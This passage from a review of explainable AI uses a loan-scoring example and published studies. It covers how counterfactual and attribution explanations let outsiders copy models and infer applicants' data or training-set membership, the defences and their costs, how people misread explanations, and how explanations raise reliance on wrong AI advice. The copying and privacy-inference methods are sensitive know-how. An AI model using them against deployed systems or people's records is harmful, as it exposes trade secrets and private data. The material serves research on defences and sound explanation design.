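Attributions can be just as revealing when the rule is this simple. An applicant who knows the bank's averages can work out each weight by dividing the attribution by the difference between their own value and the average. For job tenure, this gives −6 ÷ (1 − 3) = 3. The approval threshold stays hidden.

### Why complex models take many more

A complex model's decision boundary has many pieces, and a counterfactual reveals only one point on one of them. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) studies decision trees and random forests, which divide people into boxes using cutoffs such as "income below 4,000". Ten cutoffs for each of three inputs can create 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 boxes, and ten cutoffs for each of ten inputs can create about 26 billion. In the worst case, an outsider would have to ask about every box to learn the whole boundary.

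Real models are usually much simpler than the worst case. Khouna and colleagues rebuilt decision trees and forests exactly, and the number of queries they needed grew more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because many of its trees repeat one another. But they relied on a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within any range of inputs the user chooses. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that deployed services rarely offer this.

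### How well copying works in experiments

An approximate copy takes less effort than an exact one and may be all a competitor needs. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied small neural networks that predicted income (Adult Income), reoffending (COMPAS) and missed credit card payments (Default Credit). The table shows the copies' fidelity to the originals. The ranges cover different assumptions about what the copier knew and how the explanation software worked.

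| Dataset | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | No explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

These copiers had data similar to the original training data. Without it, fidelity on Adult Income after 1,000 queries fell to between 84% and 86%.

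The last column probably overstates how useful counterfactuals are. On Adult Income, the copies made without explanations predicted people's true income group 76% of the time. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so these copies may have done little more than put everyone in the larger group. A stronger method without explanations would have narrowed the gap.

Magara and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME more carefully. They took a published model-copying method that uses these explanations to choose which inputs to vary, and compared it with a version that chooses them at random. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model type, using SHAP's rankings changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), so they gave no overall advantage. LIME's rankings did no better.

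LIME divides inputs such as income into bands, and the edges of those bands did help copiers, by up to 41 points, because they were useful values to query. By default, though, the edges are quartiles of the background data and do not depend on the model, so a copier with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues built a method that requests no explanations, and its copies were on average 3.8 points more faithful than those of the original method with explanations.

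Their copier had similar data, saw the model's probabilities and knew what type of model to imitate. When its data left out most of the categories that the model predicted, using the service's own band edges instead of the copier's added about 5 points. The results also do not cover counterfactuals, which reveal the decision boundary directly, or gradients, which reveal the weights of a linear model in a single answer. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) describe an experiment in which a copier needed 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 plain predictions, to recognise handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. They conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting, and that researchers should always test the same copier with and without explanations.

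### What an explanation reveals about its recipient

Reversing the calculation that recovers the bank's weights can reveal an applicant's personal data. Suppose the refused applicant shows the attributions to a landlord who knows the weights and the averages. The attribution to income is −2, the weight is 2 and the average income is 4,000, so the landlord can calculate that the applicant's income in thousands is 4 + (−2 ÷ 2) = 3, even though the explanation doesn't state it.

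Oksuz and colleagues discuss several studies of how explanations can reveal personal data. Toma and Kikuchi proved that a linear model's inputs can be reconstructed exactly from exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues reconstructed inputs approximately using commercial explanation services from Google and Microsoft, and recovered the inputs that mattered most to the model more reliably than the rest. Duddu and Boutet used explanations to infer people's race or sex more accurately than they could from predictions alone. This worked even when the model used neither trait, because other inputs were correlated with them.

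None of these people had to be in the training data, so protecting the training data would not have helped them. A bank should protect a stored explanation as carefully as the application itself, by restricting who can open it and deleting it when the bank no longer needs it.

### What explanations reveal about people in the training data

Knowing that someone's record is in a training set can reveal private information about them. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, everyone in the training data has had cancer. Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record is in the training data.

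Attributions can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Small changes to those records have little effect on the output, so their gradients are small. A new person's record is more likely to be near the boundary, where gradients are larger. Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested this on six datasets in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019). Half the records they checked were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

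| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did gradients reveal membership? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | Type of shopper | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas | A hospital patient's main procedure | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Object in a photograph | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital | Whether a diabetic patient is readmitted | 64% | 61% | No |
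| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 85% | 85% | No |

The Hospital and Adult models performed about equally well on training records and new ones, so there was little difference for an explanation to reveal. The photograph models had memorised much of their training data, but their gradients varied too much between images for this test to work. Shokri and colleagues also found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who could already measure the model's error for each person, so explanations matter most when a service hides its confidence scores.

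Later researchers did find leaks in image models. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and, using only the explanations, found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported. The 2019 failure on photographs therefore reflected a limit of the test and doesn't show that image models are safe.

The distance between a person and their counterfactual can also indicate whether that person was in the model's training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that, on a dataset of applicants for home-equity credit, Pawelczyk and colleagues correctly flagged 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If half the people tested were in the training data, about five in six of those flagged would be. An attacker would miss most people in the training data but could be fairly confident about the few flagged. On several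 other combinations of data and method, the same approach was close to guessing.

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses brainwave readings to predict whether a person's eyes are open. Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference on this model from 58% to 77%. The increase is large, but the task is far removed from lending or medicine.

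Example-based explanations pose the most direct risk because they show real records. Shokri and colleagues examined a method that explains a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. When the decision was about a training record, the method often showed that same record. Random queries kept returning the same few unusual records, but with better-chosen queries the researchers could recover almost the whole training set when records had many inputs. Minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

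Some counterfactual methods also return another person's record. A bank might tell the refused applicant that it gave a loan to a customer with an income of 5,000, one year in the job and one missed payment. In a small town, the applicant might recognise the customer and learn about the missed payment.

### Defences and what they cost

Limiting how many explanations each person can request slows attempts to copy the model. This works better for loans, where applicants have to prove who they are, than for online services with anonymous accounts. Aïvodji and colleagues note that someone who needs only a few hundred queries to copy a model looks like an ordinary user and can spread the queries over several accounts. Strict limits also hurt honest applicants who want to compare their options.

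Adding noise to explanations can work well against membership inference. Ben Hmida and colleagues combined noise with capping extreme attributions and hiding some attributions. Together, these measures reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average, by the researchers' own measure for images. Noise has been less effective against model copying. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues describe, slightly altered explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Anyone who gets several noisy versions of the same explanation may also be able to average out the noise.

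Noise in a counterfactual can mislead the applicant. If it turns the target of 5,000 into 4,800, an applicant who reaches 4,800 scores 9.6 + 3 − 4 = 8.6, and the bank refuses again. The bank could instead round up to 5,500, which is always enough but asks for 500 more than necessary. Otto and colleagues found that such a safety margin doubles the number of queries someone needs to copy the model. For the loan formula, that means eight queries instead of four, which is still too few to be much of an obstacle.

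Differential privacy protects the training data by adding noise while the model trains, so that no single record has much influence. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, the training must satisfy

P(model in S, trained on D) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, trained on D′) + δ

for every set S of possible models, where δ is a very small number. At ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, ignoring δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Ezzeddine and colleagues tested values from 1 to 10.

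The guarantee also covers any explanation that software computes only from the trained model. It does not cover the person receiving the explanation or keep the decision rule secret. The noise can make the model less accurate and its explanations less useful. Oksuz and colleagues cite an image study in which settings that reduced membership leakage substantially damaged both.

A deployer can use synthetic people instead of real ones in example-based explanations. The bank could invent an applicant, run the case through its model and truthfully say that this person would get a loan. The example protects customers only if it isn't a near copy of a real record. Replacing the exact values in a real record with ranges is less reliable. If the bank gives an income of "4,500 to 5,500", the refused applicant might aim for 4,500 and score only 8.

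Synthetic counterfactuals still reveal the model's decision boundary. Generating them with differential privacy can blur it. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, this reduced copying of the model towards the level seen without counterfactuals, but the explanations kept only some of their value for recourse.

### Do ordinary explanations disclose trade secrets?

Martens and colleagues say that a bank reveals its income threshold if it tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have brought approval. But a model that weighs several inputs has no single income threshold. In the loan example, the minimum income is 5,000 for an applicant with one year in the job and one missed payment, but 1,500 for an applicant with two years in the job and no missed payments.

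The ICO does not expect ordinary explanations to disclose trade secrets, but it accepts that a firm may have to withhold details such as the weights of inputs. It also warns that describing how a firm treated similar people can expose those people's personal data, and it asks firms to assess this risk before deciding how much detail to give.

The ICO's view is convincing for one refusal letter, but less so for an online service that explains thousands of hypothetical cases, or for very simple models. Otto and colleagues note that banks often use linear models because regulators value explainability, and these are the easiest models to copy. A competitor who copied the formula would still lack the repayment records behind it and would struggle to keep it up to date.

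Withholding explanations may not protect a trade secret. Magara and colleagues made copies of models without using explanations, which suggests that users with unlimited queries can reconstruct much of a model from its predictions alone. A deployer that cites trade secrets should therefore show what an explanation would reveal beyond its decisions. It can also show the full decision rule to a regulator or court in confidence, as the EU's top court has required of companies that claim a trade secret.

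## What people wrongly conclude from explanations

A bank can send an applicant an accurate explanation that reveals nothing confidential, and the applicant can still draw a false conclusion from it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses the term "explainability pitfalls" for unexpected harms from explanations that nobody designed to mislead. It contrasts these with dark patterns, which are designed to trick people. Providers can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by exploiting it deliberately. Because pitfalls are unintended, designers may not notice one until people have already used the explanation.

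### Reading an attribution as a cause or as advice

The refused applicant in the loan example might wrongly conclude from the attribution of −6 for time in the job that people who change jobs don't repay their loans. If the bank doubled the weight it gives to job tenure, the attribution would become −12, but borrowers would be no more or less likely to repay.

Researchers make this mistake too. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied papers: that an input caused a prediction, that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's attribution, and that one input matters more than another for the real-world outcome. No standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions. Some attributions have a causal meaning if the user has a correct causal graph. But to draw that graph, the bank would already have to know whether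 changing jobs leads to default, which is what the reader hoped to learn from the attribution.

The claim about one-unit changes is easy to check with the loan formula, in which another year in the job adds 3 points. An applicant who took −6 as the effect of another year would think that staying in the job lowers the score.

Applicants may also treat attributions as advice and try to fix whichever input lost them the most points, such as time in the job. The size of an attribution doesn't show how hard an input is to change, or whether the applicant needs to change it. The sign can also mislead applicants about whether to raise or lower an input. Suppose another bank gives 6 points to people with two credit cards and no points to people with none or five, and the average applicant gets 4 points. Someone with no cards and someone with five both have an attribution of −4, but to gain points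 one needs more cards and the other needs fewer.

In the user study *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants wrongly took the sign and size of an attribution as evidence of which way to change the input. All participants also tried to work out which inputs mattered most from the slope or shape of the curves in ICE plots. These plots show how the output for one person changes as one input varies, but they do not rank inputs. Participants often interpreted correctly what an explanation showed directly, but made mistakes when they needed information it left out and relied on an assumption instead.

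### Reading a counterfactual as a promise

"You would have been approved with an income of 5,000" sounds like a promise to approve anyone who reaches that income. But if the refused applicant takes a new job that pays 5,000 and reapplies immediately, their tenure resets to zero. Their score is then 10 + 0 − 4 = 6, and the bank refuses them again. After changing jobs, they would have needed an income of 6,500. The bank's statement was true, but it applied only if nothing except their income changed.

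Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give a similar example. A bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more and save it for two years. Her plan relies on two assumptions:

- The advice will still be valid when she is 34 and earns $55,000.
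- Going beyond the target, for example by saving $16,000, can't hurt.

She might also assume that the bank would give similar applicants the same advice.

Higher savings or income can't hurt an applicant under a formula that always adds points for them, but they can under more complex models. Günther and colleagues show a random forest in which increasing the hours worked beyond the suggested value reverses the favourable decision. In another of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings. The counterfactual is to save 100 Deutschmarks, but this works only if the applicant doesn't also open a checking account. Few applicants would guess this condition, and an ordinary counterfactual doesn't include it.

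### Extending one explanation to every decision

The refused applicant might tell a friend that this bank cares most about how long you've been in your job. If the friend has an average income, three years in the job and four missed payments, their attributions are 0, 0 and −16, so only the missed payments count against their application.

Averaging many explanations doesn't fully solve this problem. According to *Summarize with Caution* (2022), methods that explain single predictions are not designed to describe a whole model, yet common tools, including the SHAP software, rank inputs by the average size of their attributions. Suppose half the bank's applicants earn 3,000 and half earn 5,000, while 5 in 100 have four missed payments and the rest have none. Income then has an attribution of −2 or +2 for each applicant, so its average size is 2. The average number of missed payments is 0.2,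 so their attribution is −15.2 for the five applicants who have them and +0.8 for everyone else, with an average size of 1.52. The ranking puts income above missed payments, even though four missed payments would get even a higher earner with three years in the job rejected.

People can also wrongly assume that the model didn't use an input because the explanation leaves it out. For example, an applicant may think the bank didn't consider their job because the letter doesn't mention it. But an applicant with exactly three years in the job has an attribution of zero for tenure, even though those three years added 9 points to the score. Counterfactuals mention only the inputs that change, so they can leave out others that the model used. Duplicate inputs can also hide a factor. If the bank's model used both monthly and annual income, the refused applicant's −2 might be split into −1 for each,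 and a letter that left out anything smaller than 1.5 points would not mention income. The mistake is especially serious when someone suspects discrimination and takes the absence of age or sex from a letter as proof that the model doesn't use it.

### Highlighted images and unexplained numbers

A doctor sees a saliency map that highlights part of a lung on an X-ray and concludes that the model has recognised the pneumonia. But the highlighted area might contain both a shadow from the infection and a tube inserted to treat it, and the map could look the same whichever one the model relied on.

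Günther and colleagues quote a medical paper by Ghassemi and colleagues that calls this an "interpretability gap", because people have to decide for themselves what an explanation means. Medical knowledge may make the gap harder to notice, since a doctor can easily think of a good reason to look at the highlighted part of the lung. This argument is about what such maps can show and doesn't establish how often doctors misread them.

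Numbers can make a system seem competent even to people who can't interpret them. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine being stranded space explorers and showed them videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots took identical actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in plain language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed Q-values, numbers that estimate how good each possible action is. Participants didn't know what the numbers meant or which actions they referred to.

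People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers (Q-values) more than was justified, but for different reasons. Those with a background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and rated the robot they understood least as more intelligent. Many also expected the numbers to be useful later, although Q-values can't show why the robot prefers one action to another. People without a background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

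A bad model produces numbers as easily as a good one. The bank could choose its model's weights at random and still print attributions to two decimal places. Unlabelled numbers are an extreme case, though, and the participants only watched videos. The study is good evidence about people's impressions of a system, but it doesn't establish that those impressions would lead them to accept a wrong decision.

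### How data scientists misuse explanation tools

People who build models can make these mistakes too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP with a more complex model. Everyone got a printed tutorial.

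The researchers built six common problems into the task, such as faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. One of the others decided that the jump made sense, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only three noticed that education appeared in the data twice, which made each copy look less important. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

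Two participants largely stopped using the tool because it didn't explain what they expected, but several others trusted it because it was popular or publicly available. One said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed there was a good reason the tool displayed them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. One question was what the axes of each chart represented. For charts that explained a single prediction, the answers about the score axis were as follows.

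| Answer | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Did not understand | 54.6% |

People in the last group often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Asking people to define the scores was a demanding test, because someone who can't do so may still be able to tell which input has the largest score. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge difficulty separating a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

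Some participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but they were about as likely to consider it ready for use. Across all versions of the survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready. Many relied on intuition or on performance figures that looked good, and some invented a story to make sense of the explanation.

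The GAM charts were easier to read than the SHAP charts. People who used them answered more questions correctly, were more confident and found the task less demanding. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%, so choosing the more readable one did not mean accepting much lower accuracy. But GAM users also missed faults and misunderstood scores, so using an interpretable model is not enough to prevent misreading.

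### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand complex things, such as bicycles or the tides, better than they do. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth." People's confidence usually drops when they have to explain how the thing works. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion.

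Researchers asked 40 people recruited through a university and 107 online workers to act as private lenders. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. Shading showed the SHAP value of each input, with red for inputs that raised the risk and blue for inputs that lowered it. Participants could load new requests or invent their own. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. At several points, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

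| Point at which people rated their understanding | University group | Online workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation lowered the university group's ratings of their own understanding but barely affected those of the online workers, who had spent less time on the task. The online workers became less confident only when they saw how many questions they had got wrong. By the end, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

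The university group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and the online workers 2.66. Guessing would have produced an average of 1.86. Participants had learned something about the model, though less than they thought. Every participant had seen explanations before the test, so the results don't show how much of that knowledge came from the explanations and how much from looking at predictions.

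Six of the university participants thought aloud as they worked, and they had trouble judging whether a single case was typical. After seeing a few requests, some concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, overlooking the effect of another input, such as gender. Some expected each input to push the risk steadily in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

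Researchers cannot detect a false sense of understanding by only asking people whether they understand an explanation. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) discuss their study of 32 people who read short or detailed descriptions of a system's training data. The detailed descriptions made people feel they understood the system better. Participants also critiqued the system, but they could reach different, defensible conclusions from the same information, so their critiques were a poor test of whether their actual understanding had improved too. Their increased confidence could have been an illusion or an accurate response to better information.

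### Mistakes that clearer charts can't prevent

Poor display causes some misreadings. In Kaur and colleagues' study, charts had different scales, so participants misjudged how much each input contributed to a prediction. The SHAP scores were also in log-odds, a unit that few people outside statistics use. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. Using the same scale across charts and plain units would prevent such mistakes.

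Chromik and colleagues designed their shaded table partly because experts had struggled with SHAP's usual charts. Their participants still overgeneralised, which suggests that a clearer display isn't enough to prevent this. The table hid any effect smaller than one percentage point, which made it easier to read but could have made some inputs look unused.

Even readers who know exactly how the method works can make other mistakes. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know how a patient's age affects a model's prediction of heart disease. The doctor looks at a chart of many patients' SHAP values, sees that the values for age are higher for older patients, and concludes that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. In one of the researchers' examples, the predicted risk would be lower if the patient were older.

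A small invented model shows how this can happen. It gives the following risk scores to four equally common types of patient.

| Patient | No chest pain during exercise | Chest pain during exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | 0 | 6 |
| Older | 10 | 4 |

The average score is 5. For a younger patient with chest pain, the SHAP values are −0.5 for age and +1.5 for chest pain, which gives 5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 6. For an older patient with chest pain, they are +0.5 for age and −1.5 for chest pain, which gives 4. The value for age rises by 1, but the value for chest pain falls by 3, so the score falls by 2. A doctor who looks only at the chart for age can't see that the score falls, even after working through the SHAP formula.

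This can't happen in a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, such as the loan formula or a GAM. Most complex models don't work this way, but some come close within a group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model can depart from simple addition in such a group, based on how much each input's SHAP value varies among patients with the same value of that input. If the average variance is at most ε for each of d inputs, a sum of separate effects reproduces the model's output in that group with a mean squared error of at most d² × ε. With 10 inputs and ε = 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1.

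The provider can calculate this, but a doctor who sees only the usual charts can't. Günther and colleagues therefore want providers to state which conclusions an explanation supports, even if that means admitting that a chart doesn't support the obvious one.

### How far training helps

Studies disagree about whether experience protects people from misreading explanations. In the survey of 197 people by Kaur and colleagues, those who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately and were less confident in the explanations and the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the pattern was clear.

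A newer, smaller study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage. The researchers gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists a SHAP tutorial and a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Novices answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly and experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Novices spent a larger share of their session on the tutorial and examined the charts more thoroughly, while experts skimmed the charts and relied more on what they already knew.

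The two groups also made different mistakes. Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the model and checked little else. Several experts wrongly blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model, and trusted it less as a result. Only two recognised that the charts helped reveal those problems. Even after the tutorial, another expert couldn't tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, meaning the effect of a one-unit change.

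Both groups still got about three-quarters or more of the answers right, which suggests that data scientists can learn to read these charts for many purposes. Novices also used the charts to question their own intuitions. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten machine learning practitioners successfully used an explanation tool to answer questions about a model. Some struggled with background concepts, and the researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need good tutorials.

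In the robot study, a background in AI did not stop people from trusting numbers too much. In the 2024 version of *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl propose training designers and users to recognise pitfalls, with exercises about what could go wrong. In 2021, they had listed measuring the effects of such training as an open question.

Training can teach people that an attribution isn't a cause, or that a missing input may still matter, but it can't supply information that the explanation leaves out. A trained applicant who sees a score of −4 for credit cards will know not to infer from it which way to change the number of cards, but still won't know whether to get another or cancel one. Loan applicants are also unlikely to receive this training before they are refused a loan.

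People may not need to fully understand an explanation to use it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think the EU's data protection law requires of explanations, one participant thought SHAP charts helped people understand the model, while two thought they could be misleading. Participants also saw some value in the charts for customers who want to contest a decision, because the charts indicate where to ask further questions. For example, an applicant who has never missed a payment can object to "missed payments: −4" without knowing how SHAP works.

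## How explanations affect reliance on wrong outputs

In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Explanations were most helpful for catching errors when they gave people a quick way to check the answer itself. A loan officer can reject a bad recommendation if the reason given for it is visibly bad, but usually doesn't know the applicant's history well enough to spot some false reasons that the applicant would notice.

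### Two errors that overall accuracy can hide

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure overreliance as the percentage of an AI system's wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Suppose a bank's loan officers review 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Their overreliance is the percentage of the 20 wrong recommendations that they accept, and they underrely when they reject any of the 80 right ones.

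| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 15% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 30% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

With the explanations, the officers follow 14 wrong recommendations instead of 6, but an evaluation that measured only accuracy would show no difference. If the model's errors fall mostly on self-employed applicants, the explanations make decisions about them worse while improving decisions about everyone else.

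These percentages don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because an officer who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can test this by asking people to decide both before and after they see the advice. They then count how often people who were wrong at first switch to the right answer, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

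Asking people how much they trust a system is no substitute for measuring how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. Clinicians may also say they are sceptical of AI advice but follow it in practice, according to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025).

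### Why an explanation can make a wrong output convincing

People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, as participants in the robot study did with numbers they couldn't interpret. They then accept the output without examining the reasons given for it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of being right, often without noticing. Suppose a loan officer believes that one recommendation in ten is wrong and would spend 30 minutes to avoid a bad decision. A check that always catches errors is then worth 30 ÷ 10 = 3 minutes per case. If checking the file takes ten minutes, the officer will skip it and accept the recommendation. An explanation that cuts the check to two minutes makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation also makes the model seem more competent, so that the officer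 expects only one error in fifty, the check is worth just 36 seconds and the officer will skip it even at two minutes.

A reason can be plausible, and even true, without showing that the answer is right. If the model recommends refusing a loan because of short job tenure, the loan officer can confirm from the file that the applicant has been in the job for one year. This doesn't establish that the applicant would default, but the officer may feel that they have checked the recommendation.

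### When people and AI are equally good

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in the early studies that seemed to show explanations improve decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that got people to follow the AI more often, including blind trust, would therefore have improved their results. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone achieved 87.0%.

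Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences, based on a test preparation book.

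On the beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining its answer. Working with the AI clearly improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not measurably improve it further. The other two tasks had similar results. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

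For the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% in the cases where the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those cases right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers may have learned from such obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried explanations that argued for both sides when the AI was unsure. Workers agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A worker who doubts a wrong answer must still find the right one.

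### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). The clinicians saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. In four of the twelve, the researchers had made a poor choice the top recommendation.

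Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation, which said only that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with either a list of four features of the patient's history that contributed to the prediction or relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without any advice.

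| Recommendation | No explanation | Placebo | Patient features | Prescribing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.394 | 0.357 | 0.397 | 0.390 |
| Incorrect | 0.298 | 0.311 | 0.262 | 0.327 |

Incorrect recommendations lowered the average score to 0.299. When the researchers compared each explanation type with no advice, only incorrect advice with patient features was significantly worse. They found no significant differences between the explanation types. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that they made it more harmful. The placebo result also doesn't support the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people accept wrong advice.

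The clinicians ignored good advice too. Following every recommendation would have produced a score of 0.667, but clinicians with advice scored only 0.356, almost the same as without it. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of the time among those not familiar with it at all. Clinicians with more familiarity also tended to score lower. By being sceptical, they avoided wrong recommendations but also missed the benefit of right ones, which were twice as common.

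Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations could expose a biased model. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without heat maps of a patient's chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure.

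Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. In the University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients.

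Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss from biased predictions, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave a substantial loss. This was a favourable test for explanations because the heat maps contained clues to the fault, though clinicians had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was relying on the patient's age.

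Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce accuracy even without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. With wrong advice, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%, among inexperienced ones.

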